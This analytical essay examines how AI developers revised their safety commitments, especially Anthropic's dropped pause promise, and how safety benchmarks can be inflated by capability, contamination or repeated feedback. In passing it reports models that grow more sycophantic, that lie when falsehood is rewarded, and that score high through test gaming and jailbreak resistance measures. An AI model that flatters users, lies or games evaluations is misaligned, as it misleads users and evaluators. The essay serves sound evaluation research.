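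A sceptic could conclude that Anthropic changed its safety thresholds whenever its models came close to them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives this some support. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review was part of a wider assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, in which METR also estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

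On 10 November, however, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A company that had reworded the threshold purely to avoid meeting it would be unlikely to have volunteered this.

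Williams and Freund describe an incentive that fits the whole sequence better. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. Declaring it became easier once the consequences were lighter. Anthropic then warned the public more frankly, but the warning no longer triggered most of what it used to. Under version 2.2, a model at the higher level would have needed at least ASL-4 security. Version 3.0 instead commits Anthropic to security research, full logs of its internal AI development, more testing and published risk reports.

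### Retreat by other companies

The Summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most prominent evidence that other developers have also retreated. One of its main findings is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach danger thresholds. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

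For the last three companies, the detailed results attribute this finding to a single reviewer, so it is one expert's reading of the frameworks and not a vote of the panel. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* nevertheless credits the reviewers as a group. Anyone who relies on the finding should compare the texts.

The reviewer objected that OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework "leaves room for adjustments" that depend on competitors' behaviour. The clause, which dates from April 2025, lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection, on the grounds that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, and must also announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe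 harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, which applied even when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

The reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks. Its chief executive, like Anthropic's, has suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Google DeepMind has also broadened its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models. Meta's newer framework is similarly mixed. It describes threats in more detail, but reviewers criticised it for narrowing the risks it covers and giving the board no power over deployment.

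### How much weight the index can bear

The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within each area, and not every reviewer graded every area. It then averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. If two reviewers gave a company a B+ and two gave it a D+, the average would be a C+, and readers could not tell whether the reviewers had disagreed or all four had given a C+.

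Small changes in grade between editions of the index mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, when 2.3 would have kept it at C+. One passage of the index still lists it at C+. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so the two editions did not measure exactly the same things.

The evidence comes mainly from what companies publish, plus a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. The grades can therefore be too low or too high, for the same reasons as Wang and colleagues' compliance scores. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objects that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights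 and leave customers to add their own safety controls.

Companies could also make the index a target and raise their grades through paperwork before improving their safeguards. The Future of Life Institute lists ways for each company to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort", and one of the 37 indicators is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Four companies with no safety framework gained some credit in that area for having signed general commitments. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He meant this as good news, and it may be if the discussions lead to better safeguards.

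A more basic limitation of the index is that its grades don't show whether a company's safety framework has become stronger or weaker. Anthropic received the highest grade for its framework, a B-, in the same edition in which one reviewer accused the company of having "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both judgements are reasonable, because a framework can get worse and still be the best available. Tracking revisions therefore requires a separate list of the duties each company has added and dropped.

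### Why conditional pledges can bind nobody

Suppose two rival companies, Corvane and Tessaly, each promise to pause any dangerous model until its safeguards are ready, provided the other does the same. Both keep their word if both pause, but they also keep it if neither does, because neither condition has been met. If they are racing when they sign, they can go on racing indefinitely without a breach, and each can truthfully say that its promise doesn't yet apply because the other hasn't paused.

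Neither promise requires Corvane to pause first, though Tessaly's promise makes doing so less risky, because Tessaly would then have to pause too or break its promise. But Tessaly might reply that it has seen no proof of the pause, or that a third developer is still training, and Corvane would lose customers while they argued.

Anthropic's commitments since version 3.0 partly avoid this problem. The company will delay a highly capable model on its own if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, which is when a delay would hurt it least. It will delay to match its rivals if it has "strong evidence" that every rival with such a model can show it has contained the risk. In the most likely situation, a close race with at least one careless competitor, these commitments don't require Anthropic to delay. It has since added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other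 cases.

Public calls for a pause have had the same structure. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each set the condition that many companies, in both China and the United States, stop together on terms outsiders could verify. None of them specified what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents, Dario Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

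Corvane and Tessaly could escape the deadlock with a single agreement. Both would stop on 1 March, an inspector would visit both within a week, and either could resume if the inspector reported that the other had not stopped. Each company would then have to stop on a fixed date, without waiting for the other to stop first.

### Whether the pause promise ever constrained anyone

Defenders of the revisions argue that a company that stops alone hands the lead to someone less careful. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark Semafor quotes, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Defenders also argue that policies have to follow the evidence. Anthropic calls its policy a living document and considers detailed lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid".

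Critics answer that people relied on the old promise. One critic, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong that defends the change, writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The post concedes that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises as worthless. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, says that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

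Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3.0 negatively but came to view it more positively. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception for competitors, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. They prefer that it dropped the promise openly and published more about its risks. They also warn that other companies may drop their own promises without the extra transparency, and add that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's own voluntary steps.

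The critics go too far if they mean that the old policy never constrained Anthropic. The company says the policy forced it to do work that would otherwise have been hard to prioritise, and the ASL-3 safeguards took a great deal of effort to build. This evidence comes from Anthropic itself, but the safeguards exist. The policy seems to have bound the company only up to a certain level of sacrifice, which a pause would have exceeded. The critics are largely right about the pause. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before the situation it feared had arisen, and Williams and Freund had already thought it was unlikely to pause.

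New evidence justifies some revisions better than others. In 2024 Anthropic gave up a fixed safety margin between its models and its thresholds because its tests could not measure that margin reliably, and this finding led to a better promise. But Anthropic already knew that rivals might be careless, because its 2023 policy provided for them. It had changed its estimate of how much it would lose by keeping the promise. When a company says that it has learned something, readers should ask whether it learned about its models or about the burden of keeping its promise.

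### Change logs, notice periods and outside approval

A public change log is the easiest remedy, and Anthropic's is a useful model. It lists every version with its date and includes marked-up copies of the smaller revisions since May 2025. The log is least helpful for the largest change, version 3.0, which has no marked-up copy. Anthropic describes that version in the log as "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers elsewhere for the reasons. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be unreadable, so a table would work better, with a row for each old commitment showing what became of it and why.

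Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) comes closer to this for non-binding goals, by preserving the original wording of each goal after Anthropic completes or changes it. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it rewards for finding them. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026. Readers can check that claim against the original wording, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

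A log shows a weakened promise only after the change, whereas a notice period gives people time to object beforehand. Anthropic's notice was always minimal. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish a change before it took effect, but an hour's notice would have been enough, and version 3.0 allows publication on the same day. Under a rule like Corvane's, which requires 90 days' notice and bars changes for models already under test, Anthropic could not have narrowed its insider standard eight days before a launch. It would have had to meet the old standard, postpone the release or admit a breach. Anthropic made its April 2026 clarifications after readers pointed out ambiguities in version 3.0, which is some evidence that comments would have an effect.

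A notice period would be harmful if it delayed an urgent improvement, so it should apply only to changes that weaken a duty. The company should not be the only one to decide which changes those are, because it will be tempted to call a weaker duty a clarification, especially where a law can punish it for breaking its own framework.

The case for outside approval is that Anthropic can, as thezvi puts it, "change the contents at any time". Its board approves amendments to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers. Giving it a similar power over amendments that weaken the policy would be a modest extension, but it would help only to the extent that the trust is independent of the company.

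Requiring outside approval will also lead companies to promise less, because they cannot easily weaken a commitment later. Anthropic's separation of firm commitments from ambitious goals suggests a way to limit this problem. The firm commitments would be few and narrow, and an outside body would have to approve any weakening of them. The company could revise its goals freely, as long as it kept the old wording public.

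## Choosing measures that do not mistake capability for safety

A company can keep a precise promise without changing its wording and still make its models no safer if the promise relies on the wrong measure. Suppose Corvane promises that each new chatbot will beat the last on a truthfulness benchmark. It then trains a larger model on more text and does no safety work. The larger model answers more factual questions correctly, so its score rises from 70 to 80, and Corvane announces a ten-point gain in safety. Researchers call this safetywashing, which means presenting something else, usually a gain in general capability, as progress in safety. Nobody at Corvane had to lie or leak the test questions to the model, because the benchmark doesn't separate safety from factual knowledge.

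### How capability gets into a safety score

Many safety benchmarks give credit only when a model does a task both well and safely, so improvement in either part raises the score. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measures the two parts separately in models that plan actions for robots. Each task contains a danger that the model has to notice for itself. For example, if a robot must put down a knife near a child, a safe plan puts it in a drawer. Software checks whether the plan achieves the goal and whether it causes harm.

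Across 23 models, the share of plans that were both workable and safe was close to the share that worked multiplied by the share that avoided danger, whether or not they worked. Llama-3.1-405B is more than 100 times the size of Llama-3.2-3B. Its plans worked 52.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the smaller model, but they avoided danger only 52% of the time, compared with 41%. The product therefore rises from 0.2% to 27%, and it would have reached 22% even if the larger model had been no better at avoiding danger. A buyer who saw only the combined score would greatly overestimate how much better the larger model is at avoiding danger.

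This source of progress runs out once nearly every plan works. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but it produced dangerous plans for more than a quarter of them.

### The capability-correlation test

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated how common the problem was by comparing about 30 safety benchmarks with a single measure of general capability. Their method has four steps:

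1. They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning.
2. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
3. They calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. If B_ij is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and w_j is that benchmark's weight, the model's capability score is the sum of w_j × B_ij over all 12 benchmarks.
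4. They adjusted each safety benchmark so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated the Spearman correlation between its ranking of the models and their ranking by capability.

The first principal component accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores, so one number summarises their capability fairly well. For 27 base models, trained to predict text but not to hold a conversation, the figure was 78%.

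Spearman's correlation, ρ, compares two rankings of the same n models. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other.

Suppose five hypothetical models are numbered 1 to 5 in order of capability, and a safety benchmark ranks them 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. Only the last two ranks differ, by one place each, so Σd² = 2 and the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Corvane could expect to climb this ranking just by building a more capable model, so a higher score is weak evidence of safety work. But the correlation does not show that the benchmark is useless, or that capability caused the higher scores. It also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between models. All five might score between 90.1 and 90.5, a difference too small to advertise.

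Another benchmark ranks the same models 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. The differences from their capability ranks are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1, so Σd² = 14 and ρ = 0.3. Capability explains little of this ranking, but safety may not explain it either. Random scores could easily produce a correlation this high, because 41 of the 120 possible orders of five models give 0.3 or more, while only 5 give 0.9 or more.

### Results for the models of 2024

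Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low, and for comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. These are the main results for chat models:

| Area | Above 0.4 | Between −0.4 and 0.4 | Below −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching human preferences | MT-Bench 0.79; Chatbot Arena 0.62 | | |
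| Ethics | ETHICS (moral knowledge) 0.82 | | MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text games) −0.50; sycophancy −0.67 |
| Bias | BBQ, unambiguous questions 0.77; Winogender 0.76 | Discrim-Eval 0.33; CrowS-Pairs 0.29; BBQ, ambiguous questions −0.37 | |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA 0.81 | | |
| Supervising models that outperform people | QuALITY 0.89; GPQA 0.78 | | |
| Calibration (compared with accuracy) | Brier score 0.96 | RMS calibration error 0.20 | |
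| Resisting hostile inputs | ANLI 0.82; AdvGLUE 0.66 | Human-written jailbreaks −0.31; GCG attack −0.28 | TAP attack −0.43 |
| Lacking weapons knowledge | | | WMDP: biology −0.88; cyber −0.86; chemistry −0.81 |

The name of a safety area is a poor guide to whether its benchmarks track capability. More capable models were better at recognising wrongdoing in ETHICS but did worse on the sycophancy test, which measures how inclined a model is to tell users what they want to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability more than tests of behaviour do, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability.

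Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, but some measures of it also reward accuracy. If a model always states the same confidence c and is right with frequency a, its Brier score is (a − c)² + a(1 − a), and lower is better. The first term is the calibration error, and the second shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time has perfect calibration and scores 0.24. One that is 100% confident but right only 90% of the time scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The overconfident model gets the better score because it is more accurate. RMS calibration error leaves out the second term, so it hardly tracks accuracy.

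The figure of "around half" depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. The GPQA paper offers its very hard science questions as material for experiments on supervising AI, not as a safety score, so it is no surprise that GPQA scores correlate with capability. The BBQ result is more troubling. The BBQ paper includes unambiguous questions only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, which test for bias, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind used the unambiguous questions as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

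### Evidence from newer models

The 2024 results describe models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are now several generations old, but a broader study from September 2026 found a similar problem. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which gave usable rankings. They reasoned that a bias benchmark should rank models more like other bias benchmarks than like reasoning benchmarks. The benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour failed this check because, as groups, they correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than among themselves. On privacy and unsafe behaviour, however, the more capable models did worse. The overall findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

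One question in the BBQ bias benchmark describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model might choose the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

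Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks that use an AI model as the grader tend to rank models in a similar order, whatever they are meant to measure. Agreement between two such benchmarks may therefore reflect the grading method.

The capability score still works on recent models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that a single component accounts for 79% of the variation in scores across 421 models, but adds that several abilities improving together would produce the same pattern.

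The link between capability and any one safety property is less stable. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared Google's larger Pro models with its smaller Flash models and found that the larger model was more sycophantic in the Gemini 2.5 generation but slightly less so in Gemini 3.0. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that resistance to attacks improved with size in the Gemma family but worsened with size in the Qwen and Llama families. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) surveys earlier work and concludes that the direction of the link depends on the risk and often on the method. Evaluators should therefore test each benchmark on current models instead of reusing the 2024 correlations.

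### Objections to the test

Some properties depend on capability and also matter a great deal for safety. A chatbot that confuses two drugs could kill someone, and the most likely fix is a chatbot that knows more pharmacology. Ren and colleagues argue that such problems will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on the ones that won't. That is a good argument for someone funding research, but less so for a hospital, which mainly needs to know whether the chatbot confuses drugs. The hospital can use a benchmark that measures this, but it shouldn't treat a better score as proof that the developer worked on safety. Nor does a better score prove that overall risk fell, because the knowledge that prevents mistakes about drugs can also help someone make a weapon.

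The correlation also depends on which models the researchers include. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two safety benchmarks for AI agents. Across 7 models, the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. In a quarter of the random groups of 7 drawn from those 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. A study of 26 models is less sensitive to which models are included, but many of those models are closely related (eight were versions of Qwen-1.5), so they provide less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would.

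A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post that summarises the safetywashing study, also noted that more capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may have had more safety training. That training, rather than capability, could then explain their high scores. The commenter added that someone could lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by choosing models with unusually heavy safety training.

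One of the study's co-authors, adamk, agreed that the correlations do not establish a cause and may not persist in later models. He called them a starting point for learning which safety problems will remain as models grow. He proposed comparing models that had the same kind of training, ideally from the same family, and repeating the test as training methods change.

The study's base models allow a partial check, because they had not yet gone through the later training that teaches chat models to refuse requests. TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability among them, so the later training cannot explain most of the link. But resistance to jailbreaks written by people had a correlation of −0.79 with capability among base models and only −0.31 among chat models, which suggests that the training weakened that link. Wang, Han and colleagues also found that similarly capable models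 from different developers differed in safety. The objection is therefore right about some benchmarks, and the test can't replace an experiment that changes only the safety training.

### Stating the claim a score supports

Before anyone sees the results, a designer should write down what a score will be evidence for. Suppose Corvane's chatbot declines 368 of 400 harmful requests. This supports the claim that it declined 92% of those requests, in that wording, on that day. "The chatbot is 92% safe" is a much broader claim, and to make it Corvane would need a reason to believe that one general tendency to refuse explains all 400 answers.

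Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for a single tendency to refuse harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public ranking of 81 models. On three of its four sets of harmful requests, the models passed 92–94% of the items on average, so those sets were too easy to show differences between models. The fourth, HarmBench, did show differences, but no single tendency explained the results well. Statistical models better predicted answers left out of the fitting when they treated direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text as three separate abilities. A company choosing a chatbot for schoolchildren should look at each ability separately.

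The claim should also state what the benchmark leaves out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 34% state what they leave out.

Another easy check is to score a program that always gives the same answer. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. Wang, Han and colleagues calculated that always answering "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than 5 of the 21 models they tested. Refusal tests have the same weakness, because a chatbot that refuses everything gets full marks. Desai and colleagues found that models refusing more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so designers should report both rates.

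### Reporting capability alongside safety

Corvane's rise from 70 to 80 means little unless readers know what score to expect from a model of its capability. Suppose the old chatbot's 70 was the average for other companies' models of similar capability, and their models as capable as the new one average 79. Greater capability would then predict nine of the ten points, leaving one unexplained. This comparison is imperfect because the other companies have done some safety work too. If Corvane wants credit for a particular safeguard, it should test the same model with and without it.

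A designer who publishes a benchmark's correlation with capability should list the models used and report the uncertainty in the result. An outsider should choose the models, or the list should at least be fixed before the scores are known, because choosing convenient models could make almost any benchmark look independent of capability.

Ren and colleagues doubt that reporting rules will be enough. Researchers studying whether image-recognition systems could cope with corrupted pictures proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them. It is safer to build the control into the benchmark, as Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did for honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask a model a factual question in neutral terms to find out what it believes, then put it in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing a misleading press statement. A model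 that gives the same wrong answer both times is mistaken but has not lied. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so developers could not raise the honesty score just by training larger models. The measure still needs to be paired with another, because evasive answers do not count as lies and a model that dodged every question would get a perfect score.

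### Checking scores against harm outside the test

Benchmarks usually give every question equal weight, but people ask some harmful questions more often than others. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real conversations and hateful ones 0.14%. The model would therefore answer about 11 self-harm requests and 69 hateful ones per million conversations, a sixfold difference that the refusal rates alone don't show. Severity matters too, since one useful answer about a biological weapon could do more damage than thousands of insults. Yu and colleagues also want benchmarks to measure severity, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between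 levels of severity.

Agreement with a second test is helpful but limited evidence. After adjusting for capability, Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm, which measures whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and a separate jailbreak test. With only 19 models, the plausible range was 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests also measure compliance with harmful requests, so they could miss the same problems.

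Customers most need to know whether the score predicts behaviour in use. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists this as a separate kind of evidence from agreement between tests. Corvane could check by recording, before release, which of two chatbots should give fewer harmful answers according to its benchmark. After three months, outside reviewers would grade a random sample of real conversations, with users' details removed, without knowing which chatbot wrote which answer. If the benchmark's predictions were wrong several times in a row, Corvane should stop using it to support claims about safety. For harms too rare or too serious to wait for, the reviewers would need realistic trials instead, such as asking volunteers to attempt a harmless laboratory task with and without the chatbot's help.

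## Keeping test questions out of developers' reach

A benchmark that measures the right property can still produce a misleading score if the developer has prepared for its questions. Suppose Corvane's chatbot scores 90% on a publicly available safety test. Its training data may have included the questions or thousands of similar ones. Corvane may also have run dozens of versions through the test and kept the one that scored highest. Evaluators usually respond by keeping some questions secret, which reliably prevents memorisation but not training on similar questions or selecting the highest-scoring version.

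### Three routes to an inflated score

Memorisation starts with contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data. Contamination is often accidental, because developers train on much of the internet, where people post test questions. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an early sign of it: GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests general reasoning in AI, deliberately built an extreme case. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's program, which scores 100% on all the benchmark's public games by replaying human players' moves.

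A model can also practise the type of task without seeing any secret questions. Its developer can ask a model to write new puzzles in the style of the public ones and solve them, keep the solutions that a program confirms, train on those and repeat, perhaps for millions of puzzles. The foundation believes this has happened to its two earlier benchmarks, "either incidentally or intentionally". Their puzzles represent colours as numbers. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on them, it referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although its instructions mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code. The model had evidently learned from a lot of ARC material, but this doesn't show that Google was deliberately training for the test.

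Whether such practice counts as gaming depends on what claim the score is used to support. A model that has practised ARC puzzles is better at them, but the foundation wants to know how well models handle unfamiliar problems.

Repeated feedback can inflate a score even if the questions stay secret and the model never practises, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck (an effect called regressional Goodhart). If twenty versions of Corvane's chatbot would each get 74% right in the long run, the best of them will score about 79% on a test of 300 secret questions, provided luck affects each version independently. Corvane can exploit this wherever it can submit privately and publish only its best result. Developers can learn even more from exact scores when they submit answers instead of models. Corvane could work out the answer key to 300 yes-or-no questions in about 300 submissions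 by changing one answer at a time and watching the score.

| Defence | Memorised items | Practice on the type of task | Tuning through feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out items | Stops it while the items stay secret | Little help if public and secret items are alike | Little help, since each score gives something away |
| Regularly replaced items | Limits the damage from a leak | Helps if the new items differ in kind | Makes tuning to the old items less useful |
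| Query limits | Give developers fewer chances to record items | No help | Limit it directly |
| Published hash | No help | No help | No help, but lets outsiders check that the evaluator kept the test unchanged |

### How AILuminate and the ARC Prize protect their tests

AILuminate is a chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the benchmark needed, and MLCommons split them into a public practice set and a hidden official set. For version 1.1, each set has 12,000 prompts per language, 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons balanced the sets so that a chatbot should score about the same on both.

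After the official AILuminate test, a developer gets a grade report but no list of the prompts its chatbot failed. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes five grades. "Good", for example, means the chatbot had between half and one and a half times as many violations as a reference system. Small improvements usually leave the grade unchanged, which makes it hard to tune a chatbot by trial and error.

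Practice runs give developers another source of feedback. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an online practice test that uses the same private AI grader as the official test. MLCommons invites developers to keep practising until their model is ready. If the grader tended to pass any answer that opened with a warning, Corvane could discover this during practice runs and train its chatbot to open every answer that way. MLCommons bars developers from publishing practice results under its name. It also asks them not to train on the practice prompts, but it largely has to trust them to comply with that request.

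The ARC Prize Foundation has a harder time keeping its questions secret, because testing a commercial model means sending them to the developer's servers. It therefore keeps two secret sets for ARC-AGI-3, each with 55 games. It uses the "semi-private" set to test commercial models and the fully private set in its competition, where only a few trusted partners can see it. Another 25 games are public.

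The ARC Prize Foundation's current rules, set out in *ARC Prize Verified*, require every developer to agree to retain no data from the tests. The foundation admits that some questions may leak anyway, so it plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It scores a single run, caps spending at $10,000 a run, and tells developers not to use its evaluations to improve their models step by step. If it finds that a company has targeted the secret sets, it can remove the result and ban the company from future tests.

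The foundation built the secret games to differ from the public ones, to counter practice on the type of task. Its own trials suggest this matters. Researchers who had seen only a few public games wrote a harness, software that guides a model through a task. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

This defence conflicts with AILuminate's. The more the secret questions resemble the public ones, the more directly an evaluator can compare the two scores and interpret a gap between them, but the more practising on the public questions helps with the secret ones.

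### Proving that a secret test has not changed

Secrecy also makes it easier for an evaluator to cheat. It could drop the questions that a favoured company failed, and nobody outside would know. A cryptographic hash makes such a change detectable. This is a function that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. With the common SHA-256 standard, the string has 64 characters, changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. An evaluator could use it as follows:

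1. Before testing any model, it puts the questions, answers and scoring rules into one file and adds a long random number.
2. It publishes the file's hash, with the date and the name of the test.
3. It tests the models and keeps the file secret.
4. When it retires the test, it releases the file, and anyone can recalculate the hash. An auditor could do so earlier, in confidence.

The random number stops outsiders from working out the file's contents by checking guesses against the hash. Without it, a file of 20 yes-or-no answers would have only about a million possible versions, and a laptop could check them all in seconds.

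A matching hash doesn't show that the questions were good or that nobody leaked them. An evaluator could also publish hashes for ten secret tests and later reveal only the one with the most convenient results, so it has to state in advance which test counts. It should hash each question separately, because otherwise outsiders couldn't tell an honest correction to one question from a rewrite of the whole test.

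### A gap between public and held-out scores

An evaluator with both kinds of question can look for contamination by comparing the scores. Suppose Corvane's chatbot gets 82% on 500 public questions and 74% on 300 comparable held-out ones. The gap is 8 points, but another selection of questions would have given a slightly different figure. If p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of questions, the standard error of the gap is:

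√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.82 × 0.18/500 + 0.74 × 0.26/300) ≈ 0.031

The standard error is 3.1 points, so the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, runs from about 2 to 14 points. Luck in the selection of questions is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the true gap could be anything from trivial to serious. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, so the interval should be wider if many of them are variants of the same scenario.

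Before accusing Corvane of contamination, the evaluator has to rule out that the held-out questions are harder. It can test models that finished training before the public questions came out. Suppose those models score 5 points lower on the held-out set on average. Difficulty then explains 5 points of Corvane's 8-point gap. Even if the evaluator treats those 5 points as exact, the remaining 3 have an interval of about −3 to 9, which includes zero, so they don't justify an accusation. Easier held-out questions could also hide real contamination.

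The simplest way to match difficulty is to write all the questions together and assign them to the two sets at random. Any remaining difference in difficulty is then due to chance, which the standard error already covers. MLCommons comes close to this by splitting one pool of prompts.

The ARC Prize Foundation has to estimate the difference in difficulty instead, and its estimates for ARC-AGI-3 are inconsistent. In its technical report it calls the public games easier than the secret ones, but in its current policy it calls them harder than the semi-private ones. When it verifies outside submissions, it accepts a gap of up to 15 points between public and semi-private scores on this benchmark, compared with 3 on ARC-AGI-2. It also treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private set has leaked, which makes sense when public scores are normally higher. But the foundation now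 expects semi-private scores to be higher on ARC-AGI-3, so a leak would widen the gap.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Holding out a test's questions works only if the developers being tested can't see them. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original, very difficult math problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and Epoch later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's role, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3, a model that set a record on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that an AI company was paying for them.

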